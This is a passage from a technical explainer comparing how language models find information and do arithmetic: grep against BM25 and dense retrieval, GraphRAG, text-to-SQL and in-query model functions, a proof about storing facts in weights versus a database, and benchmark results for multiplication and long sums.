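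These developers sell coding agents, and independent tests are less one-sided. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026), an agent with an embedding index answered 65.2% of questions about code correctly. An agent that delegated the search to a second agent using grep answered 46.2% correctly, at more than twice the cost per correct answer. The delegation may explain some of that gap, because the first agent saw only a condensed result. In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), combining word matching with embeddings found the right files more often than embeddings alone, and inside agents the choice of model mattered more than the choice of search tool.

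### What "RAG is dead" meant

The slogan spread in 2025 from these same companies. Latent Space's *Cline* (2025) includes a heading on "why RAG for coding is dead" and links to a Cline blog post that calls RAG a mind virus. jxnl.co's *Why I Stopped Using RAG for Coding Agents and You Should Too* (2025) quotes Nik Pash of Cline describing Cline and coding agent companies generally as "actively anti-RAG". The claim also became stronger as people repeated it. The same post reports that Claude Code's developers found RAG disappointing, whereas Cherny had said that it worked but something else worked better.

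hamel.dev's *Is RAG dead?* (2025) points out that the best-known article argued only against simple vector search for autonomous coding agents. It made no claim about retrieval in general, and Claude Code still retrieves, since it finds relevant text and reads it before answering. Husain and Clavié (2025), in *Stop Saying RAG Is Dead*, agree that one method deserved the criticism, which is to compress each document into a single vector and return the nearest ones. They reject the further idea that models with very long prompts no longer need retrieval. Somebody has to pay for all that text on every question, and models get less accurate as their input grows.

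So the dispute was partly about what "RAG" means. People who used the term for searching an index of embeddings could say that coding agents had abandoned RAG, but the broader meaning covers any way of finding the relevant passages, including those agents' use of grep.

### Text search and vector search on chat histories

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with vector search on 116 questions from LongMemEval, a test of whether an assistant can recall facts from past conversations. Each question came with its own history of 39 to 66 chat sessions. The model could use either grep or vector search, but not both, and the vector search included a reranker.

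They also varied the harness, which is the program that builds the model's prompt, runs its tool calls and passes back the results. One was their own, called Chronos. The others were the command-line agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Finally, the harness either put search results straight into the prompt or saved them to a file that the model had to open. Accuracy for four of the ten pairings of model and harness was:

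| Model and harness | Vector, in prompt | Grep, in prompt | Vector, in file | Grep, in file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 83.6% | 93.1% | 81.9% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 75.0% | 76.7% | 79.3% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 75.9% | 93.1% | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 62.9% | 86.2% | 72.4% | 85.3% |

With results in the prompt, grep beat vector search in all ten pairings, though the narrowest win was by two questions out of 116. With results in a file, each method won five. Moving Claude Opus 4.6 from Chronos to Claude Code with the same search method lowered its score by 16 points. That drop is larger than the gap between grep and vector search in seven of the ten pairings.

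Two details weaken the case for grep. Chronos begins each question by putting the top 15 vector results in the prompt, so its grep runs seem to have had some help from vector search. In another experiment, Sen and colleagues varied how many chat sessions the model had to search. The largest setting used the complete history, as in the table above, but the scores were very different. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 94.0% with grep instead of 76.7%, and vector search beat grep in five of the nine pairings that had results for both. Sen and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Together, the two experiments show that grep can compete with vector search on small histories, but not that it is better.

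Sen and colleagues suggest that grep did well because the answers were often exact dates, counts or names that appear word for word in the history. They do not claim that grep does well in general.

### Text search on research questions

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 830 research questions and fixed corpus of BrowseComp-Plus. It answered 69.0% correctly with a strong dense retriever, for $1,440, and 80.0% with Claude Code's terminal tools, such as grep, and no retriever, for $1,016. The harness changed along with the search method, so we can't attribute the whole 11-point gain to grep.

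A test with a simpler harness supports the same conclusion. On 100 of the questions, GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, scored 45% with the dense retriever, 61% when it could only run grep and read files, and 73% with a full set of shell commands, which let it chain searches together. The full set cost twice as much per question as the retriever, while grep and file reading alone cost less.

The agent with shell commands did better even though it came across fewer of the documents that supported an answer, on average 28.0% compared with 56.7% for the agent with the dense retriever. The retriever showed its agent only short snippets of documents that average more than 5,000 words, while the shell agent could search inside a document once it had found it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 176 questions correctly only when it used the shell, and on 142 of these the agent with the retriever had found at least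 one supporting document.

This supports one of the main arguments against top-k retrieval, that good reasoning can't recover text the retriever left out. It also suggests a simple remedy, which is to let the model open and search the documents the retriever returns.

### What reading costs as the collection grows

In the same experiments, the method worked less well as the corpus grew. When Li, Zhang and colleagues doubled the corpus to about 200,000 documents by adding unrelated web pages, Claude Code's accuracy on a sample of 100 questions fell by 13.6 points, and its tool calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9 per question. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and Claude Code ran out of tool calls on 20 questions.

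Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *BM25 Wins at Scale*. Their corpus imitates a company's records, such as emails, chat threads, tickets and wiki pages. They kept the same 500 questions, the documents that answer them, and a set of misleading documents, but kept adding background material until the corpus had grown from 1,144 documents (1.7 million tokens) to 511,959 documents (601 million tokens).

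A model can't just read all of that. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, reading the small corpus would cost $5.10 per question and the large one about $1,800. A shop with 40 documents of 500 tokens each has only 20,000 tokens, which cost 6 cents to read, so it could put every policy in the prompt and skip searching.

With grep, the computer scans everything, which is cheap, and the model reads only the matches. But the matches grow with the corpus. Take a word that appears in 1% of documents:

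| | 1,144 documents | 511,959 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Files that contain the word | 11 | 5,120 |
| Tokens to read them all | about 16,000 | about 6 million |
| Cost at $3 per million | 5 cents | $18 |

The model therefore has to narrow the search with more words, and each added word risks excluding a document that uses different wording. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested an agent whose grep tool took a single string and returned at most 30 file names, so it would have shown 30 of the 5,120 matching files, in no order of relevance. The agent's reading tool returned only the first 8,000 characters of a file.

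BM25 doesn't have this problem, because it scores every passage and returns the best five from a corpus of any size. One BM25 search and one answer took about 5,800 tokens per question, or under 2 cents. The file-searching agent averaged 226,000 tokens (68 cents) on the smallest corpus, and about 895,000 ($2.69) on the largest in a later run with 150 of the questions. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the answers in every system. Scores are the average share of required facts in each answer, with zero for an answer that is wrong overall:

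| Documents | File-searching agent | BM25, one search | Dense retrieval, one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 77.4 | 74.7 | 58.1 |
| 6,980 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 51.0 |
| 42,587 | 58.9 | 61.2 | 40.7 |
| 131,876 | 50.9 | 55.2 | 36.0 |
| 511,959 | 30.7 | 50.5 | 29.9 |

BM25 overtook the agent when the corpus reached around 10 million tokens, but the agent stayed within about 4 points until the corpus passed 150 million. The agent's score dropped sharply only at full size, where it used up its 80 model calls on 31% of questions. It kept an advantage on questions that require everything on a subject, scoring 56 to BM25's 27 at 42,587 documents.

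### Ranking first, then exploring

The most useful test in the study replaced grep with BM25 as the agent's search tool, using 150 questions and keeping the same model and call limit. On the full corpus, the agent with BM25 scored 69.4, a single BM25 search scored 54.8, and the agent with grep scored 36.9. With BM25, the agent needed about 6 calls per question instead of 36, and used a ninth of the tokens. It also had the highest score of the three on the smallest corpus.

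The agent with grep failed at finding documents, not at reading them. On the full corpus, it found a relevant document for only 39.0% of questions, compared with 71.6% for a single BM25 search. When it did find one, it scored 85.9 to BM25's 73.8, although the two averages cover different sets of questions.

A model that calls a retriever as a tool was therefore the best system at both sizes. The size of the collection determines whether a search needs ranking. Searching half a million documents requires an index and searching 40 files does not, whether a fixed pipeline or a model starts the search.

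BM25's lead over dense retrieval may not carry over fully to other collections. The misleading documents resembled the right ones in meaning but had the wrong version, date or decision, which favours exact matching. The embedding model was also small. Chen and colleagues had found that a newer dense retriever beat BM25 on BrowseComp-Plus.

Exact matching also works less well when questions and documents use different words. When Wang, Xu and colleagues reworded the questions for the smallest corpus, BM25 scored 63.9 and the agent with grep scored 73.3, compared with about 82 and 86 on 150 questions with the original wording. The agent's score dropped less, presumably because it could try other words. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), errors left over from converting PDF files to text also made simple word searches noticeably worse.

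Several systems combine ranking with direct searching. *Dr-DCI* (2026) describes a tension between the scale of ranked search and the control of direct file access. In *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026), BM25 picks a working set of documents, and the agent uses shell commands to explore only that set. When the BrowseComp-Plus corpus grew from 100,000 to a million documents, this system's accuracy with GPT-5.4 mini rose from 77% to 81%. But in *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), the same design's accuracy fell from 77% to 69% at a million documents. The added documents there were long articles, which contain more accidental matches. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) instead builds an index that supports narrow searches by word and position. Its accuracy stayed between 70% and 74% as the corpus grew from 100,000 to 800,000 documents.

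The developers' objections to indexes also apply less to BM25 than to embeddings. Building an index of embeddings requires a model, and storing it often requires an outside service. A BM25 index needs no model and can sit on the same machine as the files. It can still go out of date, but updating it when a file changes takes little computation. An engineer at a search-database company, speaking at the conference AI Engineer (2026), defended embeddings as cached compute. The computer works out what each document is about once and reuses the result for every later question, whereas an agent with grep starts again each time.

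### Whether more preparation pays

If some preparation helps, more might help further. GraphRAG methods process the corpus before any question arrives, and most of them link the people, places and other things it mentions into a graph, so that a search can follow links from one passage to the next. In *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that searches repeatedly can do without the graph by giving the same agents either a plain dense retriever or one of five graph-based ones.

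On ordinary factual questions the graph added little. The difference appeared on three sets of questions that take several steps, such as HotpotQA. The table gives the share of answers that contained the correct one, for models with 7 billion parameters:

| How the model searched | HotpotQA, dense | HotpotQA, best graph | Average lead of the graph, three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 19.0% | 46.7% | 27.2 points |
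| Search-o1, which searches when its reasoning calls for it | 33.8% | 42.8% | 21.6 points |
| GraphSearch, which splits up the question | 38.2% | 58.6% | 31.6 points |
| An agent trained by reinforcement learning | 35.8% | 53.4% | 25.6 points |

Fan and colleagues conclude that agentic search narrows the gap. Their figures support this only weakly, since the graph's lead shrank with Search-o1 but grew with GraphSearch. The comparison also favours graphs, because it uses the best of the five graph methods for each set of questions. Larger models depended somewhat less on the graph. Among agents trained by reinforcement learning, the graph's lead across four question sets fell from 14.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 9.8 with 7 billion, though both sizes are very small by current standards.

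Wang, Xu and colleagues tried to scale HippoRAG 2, which was usually the best graph method in those tests. Building its graph for a corpus of 155 million tokens used 724 million language-model tokens, and the finished system scored 41.0, about 14 points below BM25. They estimated that another method, LightRAG, would need 102 billion tokens for the full corpus, or about four years on one server.

A graph helps, if at all, when the answer depends on facts in several linked documents. The refund request also takes several steps, but only one of them depends on the shop's documents, so a graph of those documents would not connect the other steps.

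## Databases: looking a fact up and computing an answer

The refund request also depends on the customer's order, which is a row in the shop's database. A database holds stored facts, as a corpus does, but software reaches them by running a program, as it does with a tool. Most business databases keep their facts in tables, and programs read those tables with a language called SQL. The query for her order might be:

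```sql
SELECT price, order_date FROM orders WHERE order_id = 48213;
```

The database returns 340 dollars and a date, both of which were in the table before she wrote.

### One language that reads, computes and changes data

SQL can do much more than fetch a row. Wang and colleagues, who sort the uses of tools into perception, action and computation, found an SQL example for each:

| Statement | Effect |
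|---|---|
| SELECT SQRT(16) / 10 | Calculates 0.4 without reading any table |
| SELECT name FROM data | Reads stored names |
| INSERT INTO data | Adds a row |
| INSERT INTO counts, followed by a query that counts the rows in each group | Reads one table, computes the counts and stores them in another |

A tool that runs any SQL the model writes can therefore look facts up, compute new ones or alter the records, depending on the query. The shop can limit the risk by giving the model a read-only login and handling refunds through a separate tool.

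### From a question to a query

In text-to-SQL, a model writes the SQL for a question in ordinary words. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, give the example of a table of orders and the question of how many orders customers placed in 2023. The model has to match "how many" to SQL's counting function and "in 2023" to the column that holds the year:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;
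```

A typical system works as follows:

1. The software shows the model the structure of the database, called its schema: the tables, their columns, and the type of data in each. It may add descriptions and a few sample values, but the model doesn't see most of the rows. If the schema is too long for the prompt, the model first picks tables from a catalogue.
2. The model writes a query.
3. The software runs the query, and the database returns either rows or an error.
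4. If there is an error, such as a column name that doesn't exist, the software adds the message to the context and the model tries again.
5. The model answers the question from the returned rows.

Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas*, measured how much the parts of such a system matter. They wrote 900 questions, with help from a language model, about the database of DevRev, a software company. Their complete system answered 91.7% correctly, according to a judge model. They then removed or simplified one part at a time:

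| Part removed or simplified | Fall in correct answers |
|---|---|
| Details of each column beyond its name and type, such as sample values | 15.0 points |
| Repair instructions for each type of error, and the record of failed attempts | 13.2 points |
| Fetching more tables when an error shows that one is missing | 8.5 points |
| Automatic checks before the query runs | 5.9 points |

Withholding information about the data caused the largest loss. A model can write valid SQL and still fail if it doesn't know whether a column of whole numbers holds a count or a yes/no flag.

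Repairing a query depends on an error message, but many wrong queries run without producing one. Suppose the customer's order has two items, which the shop lists in a second table. A query that joins the two tables and adds up the order price will count the price once for each item and return 680 dollars instead of 340. Varadharajan and colleagues have a model inspect each query for this kind of fault before it runs. Another check compares the result with the question, and would reject a list of several hundred tickets as an answer to "how many tickets".

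### A total over 1,200 orders

Suppose the shop's manager asks how much customers spent in July on orders they later returned. The database has 10,000 order records, and 1,200 of them match. If the matching orders average 85 dollars, the answer is 102,000 dollars.

A RAG system could treat each record as a passage, rank all 10,000 against the question, and put the top 20 in the prompt. Even if all 20 are matching orders, they are only 1.7% of the 1,200 that match. Those 20 orders would total about 1,700 dollars. A better ranking can't help, because the prompt would still include only 20 records.

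Returning more records creates other problems. A retriever ranks records but doesn't determine where the matches stop, so the developer would have to know in advance that the right number is 1,200. If 5% of the top 1,200 were wrong, the list would include 60 orders that don't belong and leave out 60 that do. The model would also have to add up 1,200 amounts or copy them all into a calculator call. If the model searched repeatedly instead, retrieving 20 records at a time, it would need at least 60 searches, even if none of the results overlapped.

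SQL needs one query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
WHERE order_month = '2026-07' AND status = 'returned';
```

The database checks every row, adds up the ones that match, and returns to the model a total that wasn't stored anywhere. A retriever could have found the July total only if somebody at the shop had anticipated the question and written the answer into a report.

### Questions about what customers wrote

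The manager might instead ask how many complaints are about parcels that arrived damaged. The database stores complaints as free text. SQL can find every complaint that contains the word "damaged", but this search would miss "the vase was in pieces" and include "the box was late but not damaged". A dense retriever is better at matching meaning, but it would again return only the top few complaints, so it couldn't provide the total.

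Biswal, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Text2SQL is Not Enough*, proposed table-augmented generation (TAG) for questions that need both. It has three steps:

syn(R) → Q

exec(Q) → T

gen(R, T) → A

Biswal and colleagues describe a system that turns a request into a query, runs the query to get a table of data, and has a model write the answer from the request and the data. They treat RAG and text-to-SQL as special cases of this process. In RAG, the query is the question's embedding, running it is a similarity search, and one model call writes the answer. Text-to-SQL stops after running the query. On this description, a retriever and a database tool differ mainly in the kind of query they accept.

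The wider scheme also lets a model make judgements while the query runs. One test question is about the grade span of the school with the highest longitude in Silicon Valley. The table lists cities but not regions. Ordinary code first extracts the distinct city names, and a model picks the ones in Silicon Valley from this short list. Ordinary code then keeps the schools in those cities, sorts them by longitude and reads off the grade span, so the model never has to compare longitudes.

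Biswal and colleagues wrote 80 such questions, half of which needed outside knowledge and half a judgement about text, such as which comments were most sarcastic. They scored 60 of them by exact match, using Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| RAG, ten rows | 0% |
| RAG, with a model reranking the rows | 2% |
| Text-to-SQL | 17% |
| SQL to fetch rows, then a model to answer | 13% |
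| Hand-written TAG programs | 55% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because people who knew the tables wrote a separate program for each question. The 55% therefore shows what the division of labour can achieve when people plan it. The questions were also chosen to need more than plain SQL, and the model is now old. RAG's failure is more informative, since most of the questions required comparing, sorting or counting across many rows.

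### Running a model inside the query

Large database platforms now offer this division of labour within SQL itself. Snowflake, BigQuery and Databricks have functions that call a language model on each row while a query runs. In a simplified version of Snowflake's syntax, the shop could sort July's complaints by subject and count them:

```sql
SELECT AI_CLASSIFY(complaint_text,
         ['damaged', 'late', 'wrong item']) AS subject,
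       COUNT(*)
FROM complaints
WHERE complaint_month = '2026-07'
GROUP BY subject;
```

A model reads each complaint and chooses a label, and the database does the counting. The date condition keeps the cost down, because without it the database would call a model for every complaint the shop has ever received.

The same query may now return different results each time it runs. In *Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 465 questions that need such functions, and ran each reference query at least 65 times to remove those whose results varied. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 70.3% of its queries returning the right result, and the best open model, Kimi K2.5, scored 58.1%. Of Claude's queries, 99.4% ran without an error, so for about 29% of the questions the database returned a wrong result with no warning.

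Liu, Xu and colleagues examined 30 questions that three strong models all failed. The models used a wrong table or column in 57% of them and a wrong filter in 47%; some questions had both errors. In 23%, the reference answer was doubtful.

### How accurate text-to-SQL is on company databases

The best-known realistic test is *Spider 2.0*, whose questions come from company databases that often have more than a thousand columns. In its original experiments, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of the tasks, compared with 91.2% on the first version of Spider, which uses much simpler databases. Scores have since risen quickly. On Spider 2.0-Snow, the part of the test with only text-to-SQL questions, the system described in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) scored 94.15%, the third-highest score on the public leaderboard at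 the time.

Some of that rise came from giving the model a semantic layer, a curated description of what each database's tables and terms mean. The paper compares the system's score with 23% to 31% for agents that saw only the raw schema, but those agents used older models, so the semantic layer can't account for the whole gap. One of them, ReFoRCE, scored 31.3% with o1-preview, but its best published entry scored 62.9%, according to Varadharajan and colleagues.

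A high score on this test also means less than it seems to. Jin, Choi and colleagues, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow annotations they audited. A system that matches nearly all the reference answers therefore can't be right nearly all the time, unless the maintainers have since corrected most of the errors or the errors don't affect the results. XLANG Lab, which maintains the test, released all the reference answers in December 2024 so that developers could score their own systems, but developers can also tune their systems to those answers.

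BIRD, an older test on 95 databases, has more room for improvement. Dave and colleagues give 81.67% as the best published result, while BIRD's own leaderboard lists 92.96% for human data engineers and students. BIRD also has similar faults. Jin and colleagues found errors in 52.8% of a subset of its questions, and when they corrected its development questions, some systems moved as many as nine places in the ranking.

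A system that does well on public tests may still fail on one company's data. On the DevRev questions, three rival systems scored between 27% and 37%, against 91.7% for the one that Varadharajan and colleagues had designed for that database. DevRev's tables have columns that contain lists of further records, which Spider 2.0-Snow's tables don't declare. But some of the team work for DevRev, and their scoring put the rivals at a disadvantage. It counted a query as wrong if it failed their own system's automatic checks, which reject, for example, any search for a text pattern. The 55-point gap with the best rival is probably overstated, though such rejections would have to be very common to explain all of it.

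### Why a database can hold more facts than the weights

A model could learn a database's contents in training instead of querying it. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* that such a model must grow with the number of facts, while a model that queries a database can stay the same size. A later version, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, appeared at ICLR 2026.

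They define a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". A kind of model can learn the facts if, for every possible assignment of values, some setting of its weights answers every question correctly. The number of parameters P must then satisfy:

P ≥ (|N| / b) × Σ log2 |Va|

Here |N| is the number of names, b is the number of bits each parameter holds, and |Va| is the number of values attribute a can take. The sum runs over the attributes.

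The proof is by counting. P parameters of b bits each have at most 2^(bP) settings, and each setting gives one fixed list of answers. If there are more possible sets of facts than settings, at least one set of facts has no setting that gets it right. For example, with one person and seven possible birthplaces, two bits aren't enough because they have only four settings, but three bits have eight. In general, the number of possible sets of facts is the product of all the |Va|, raised to the power of the number of names. Since 2^(bP) must be at least that large, taking logarithms gives the formula.

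In their experiments, each person has four attributes:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 7 | 2.8 |
| Birth date | 16,800 | 14.0 |
| Current address | 213 | 7.7 |
| Occupation | 100 | 6.6 |
| Total for one person | about 2.5 billion combinations | 31.2 |

Other researchers have found that language models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the 31.2 bits for each person take 15.6 parameters, and a million people take 15.6 million. The 2-bit figure comes from measurement, not from the proof. The 31.2-bit figure is correct only if the four values are unrelated. When Houliston and colleagues made relatives share a birthplace, address and occupation, smaller models could memorise the same number of facts.

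### A model that only has to copy the name

To prove the second result, Houliston and colleagues describe a model that can do the job. It is a transformer, the usual design for language models, and has at most eight layers. Given the question "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", it works like this:

1. It compares the opening words with the fixed ways of asking about each attribute. "Where was" sets a marker for birthplace.
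2. It finds the question mark and works out how many tokens the name takes up, by subtracting the closing words from the distance between the opening words and the question mark.
3. It writes the fixed start of a query for that attribute, "FIND birthplace FOR".
4. It copies the name from the question, one token at a time, by looking back the same number of places at each step.
5. It ends the query, and the database returns "Germany".
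6. It copies "Germany" into the answer.

The model needs a marker for each attribute, so the lists of numbers it passes between layers grow in proportion to the number of attributes. Most of its weights are in tables whose height and width both depend on that length, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of attributes. The number of names doesn't affect the number of parameters, because the model can copy a name without knowing anything about the person. Houliston and colleagues write out the proof for the query and say that similar steps produce the answer.

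The database still has to store at least 31.2 bits for each person, just as the weights would, but a developer can add a row without enlarging or retraining the model. The result concerns the difference between storing facts in the weights and storing them outside. It doesn't favour tool calling over RAG, since Houliston and colleagues count RAG among the tools.

### From memorising to querying

A proof that such a model exists doesn't show that training will produce it. Houliston and colleagues therefore trained small models (2,000 to 600,000 parameters) from scratch on invented biographies. Some models had to answer from memory, and others could query a database. For each number of facts, the researchers looked for the smallest model that answered at least 95% of questions correctly.

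Models without a database needed about 8.14 more parameters for each extra fact, or 33 for each person, roughly twice the 15.6 calculated above. Models with a database also needed more parameters as the number of facts grew, but only up to about 1,000 facts, or 250 people. Beyond that, the required size stayed nearly constant.

Tests on databases that the models hadn't seen in training suggest why. Models trained on fewer than 1,000 facts did worse on these databases than a model that always gives the same answer, because they had memorised the people in the training data despite having a query tool. Above 1,000 facts, the models learned the general procedure and could look up people who weren't in the training data. This threshold was found with small models and four attributes, and there is no reason to expect the same one elsewhere.

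They also trained existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on between 500 and 50,000 new facts. Memorising the facts made the models worse at choosing the most plausible ending for a sentence, a rough test of general ability. The small models lost the most, and even the larger ones declined beyond 10,000 facts. Models that learned to query a database kept nearly all of their ability and learned the format in fewer than 20 training steps. However, they must query the database and wait for the result before each answer, while a model that has memorised the fact can answer immediately.

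### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof assumes that the database is correct and that a query for a name returns exactly that person's entry. It also assumes that each name belongs to one person and that every question follows one of a few fixed patterns. The shop can't guarantee any of this. Two customers may share a name, and the customer in Lisbon wrote in Portuguese without giving an order number. Turning her message into the right query is the difficult part of text-to-SQL, and the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also applies only to recalling single facts, not to computing totals such as the July returns.

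Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried a similar idea without exact lookup. They extracted 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia into a database and trained models from the start to query it. They excluded the returned values from the training loss, as developers do with the output of other tools. Their model with 382 million parameters matched the factual precision of the older Llama 2 model with 7 billion.

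Their database compares embeddings and returns the closest entry if the similarity is at least 0.6. If no entry is close enough, the lookup fails and the software can report it. But entries for two people with similar names may both pass the threshold, so the model could receive a real fact about the wrong person.

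## Arithmetic: working it out in the model or with a calculator

A model that calls a calculator relies on it for an ability rather than a fact. Anyone who can multiply can work out 340 × 0.85 without having seen it before, so nobody has to store the answer. A customer's birthplace, by contrast, has to be stored in a database because nothing else about her determines it.

A corpus can't replace a calculator because there are too many possible calculations to list, so either the model or a program has to do the arithmetic. There are 900,000 six-digit numbers, which makes 900,000 × 900,000 = 8.1 × 10¹¹ ordered pairs to multiply. A collection with one entry for each pair would have about 39,000 times as many entries as the Wikipedia index that Lewis and colleagues searched, and it still wouldn't cover multiplication of seven-digit numbers.

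### Why multiplication is hard from left to right

People multiplying on paper start from the last digits because each column can carry into the one on its left, but a language model normally writes the first digit of the answer first. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) lists this mismatch among the causes of models' errors. The first digit of the answer can depend on the last digit of a number being multiplied. For example, 333,333 × 3 is 999,999, but 333,334 × 3 is 1,000,002. To get the first digit right without written working, the model must do nearly all of the multiplication before it starts to write the answer.

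Multiplication also has larger carries than addition. When two numbers are added, no column carries more than 1. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, give 99 × 99 as an example of multiplication. The units column is 81, so it leaves 1 and carries 8. The tens column is 81 + 81 + 8 = 170, so it leaves 0 and carries 17. The hundreds column is 81 + 17 = 98, and the answer is 9,801. The work also grows quickly with the length of the numbers. Multiplying two six-digit numbers takes 36 single-digit products, and multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400.

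The way software splits numbers into tokens makes this harder. In Ni's example, 12345 might be a single token while 12346 becomes 123 and 46, so the tens digit has no consistent position within the tokens.

A model can still learn the procedure. The University of Chicago paper *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* describes a two-layer model that failed completely under standard training. With one addition to the training, it reached 99% accuracy and learned to store partial products and fetch them later.

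Small models' wrong answers often look reasonable. Bolton and colleagues tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems, the longest of which multiplied a three-digit number by a four-digit one. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. An error of that size would change the refund by about 3 euros, and the customer would have no reason to notice.

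### Writing out the working

Written reasoning replaces one hard step with many easy ones. In multiplication, for example, the model writes down each partial product and reads it back when it needs it.

Each step still has to be right. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79 and wrote the correct partial products, 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. The steps also have to be small enough for the model. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model with about 10.6 million parameters that found partial products correctly and could add two numbers almost perfectly. It still failed at multiplication because the format made it add as many as nine partial products in a single step.

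Small error rates add up over a long calculation. If each step fails independently with probability p, the chance that N steps are all right is

(1 − p)^N

If the chance of an error at each step, p, is 1%, a model would get all 36 steps in a calculation right 70% of the time, and all 400 steps in a longer one right only 2% of the time. To get all 400 right 99% of the time, it could make no more than about one error in 40,000 steps.

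*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) roughly estimates the work in a multiplication by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of non-zero digits. For 47 × 36 the count is 4 × 4 = 16. In tests of Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI models, accuracy fell steeply as the count rose and was often near zero above 100. Multiplying two six-digit numbers without zeros gives a count of 144. The models read the numbers almost perfectly as text, images or audio, so most of the errors came from the calculation.

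Writing out every step of a calculation can be expensive. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Nearly all compared and sorted numbers perfectly, and the models did well on addition. On multiplication and division, models that reasoned little or not at all got fewer than 60% of the leading digits right before their first mistake. Models that reasoned at length did much better but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. At an illustrative $10 per million output tokens, that is 5 to 30 cents for a calculation that a calculator call could do with a few dozen tokens.

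More reasoning doesn't always help, either. Ni ran Gemini 3 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings on basic number tasks, including arithmetic, comparisons and conversions. With the highest setting, accuracy on longer numbers rose from 63.4% to 85.0%. On shorter ones it fell from 92.5% to 86.4%, and the model used 21 times as many tokens.

### How far models get without a calculator

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested how large numbers can get before a model makes a mistake. In January 2026, GPT-5.2, required to answer with only the number, correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126. Its first error was 127 × 82, for which it gave 10,314 instead of 10,414. The refund starts with a price of 340 dollars, which is outside that range.

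This measure can separate models that have the same average accuracy. The 32-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but the smaller model made its first error at 34 and the larger at 43. Sato also found signs that larger models rely less on memory. The correlation between accuracy and how often the numbers appeared in web text was 0.27 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.04 in the largest. The 32-billion-parameter model's first error, 1,006 for 34 × 29 instead of 986, is what a person might get by making a carrying mistake.

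Newer models can probably exceed GPT-5.2's limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra, answering without written reasoning, scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 short benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5.

*LLM Mental Math*, an informal check by sanand0, also suggests fast progress. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every product right, up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model was marked correct on that last product in May 2025, but the earlier result is unreliable. The JavaScript program that marked the models had rounded the answer, 121,932,631,112,635,269, so it would have marked a correct response wrong.

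The best recent measurements come from Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand gave leading models 220 problems, 20 at each length, with reasoning at a high setting, no tools in the prompt and a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The table shows how many of the 20 each model got right:

| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 10 digits | Products, 20 digits |
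|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3 |

The top four models got every product right, including the 20-digit ones, which take 400 single-digit products each. They made mistakes only on long sums, probably because the model has to keep track of its position through as many as 2,000 digits. Many failures happened because the model ran out of tokens, including 17 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 18 failed 1,000-digit sums and all 17 of GPT-OSS-120B's failed 20-digit products.

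The seven wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, were complete, well within the budget, and looked just like the right ones. One or two errors at a given length may be luck, since each model tried each problem once. The perfect scores also don't rule out a small error rate. Each of the top four models got all 120 products right, but a model that fails on 1% of products would do that about 30% of the time.

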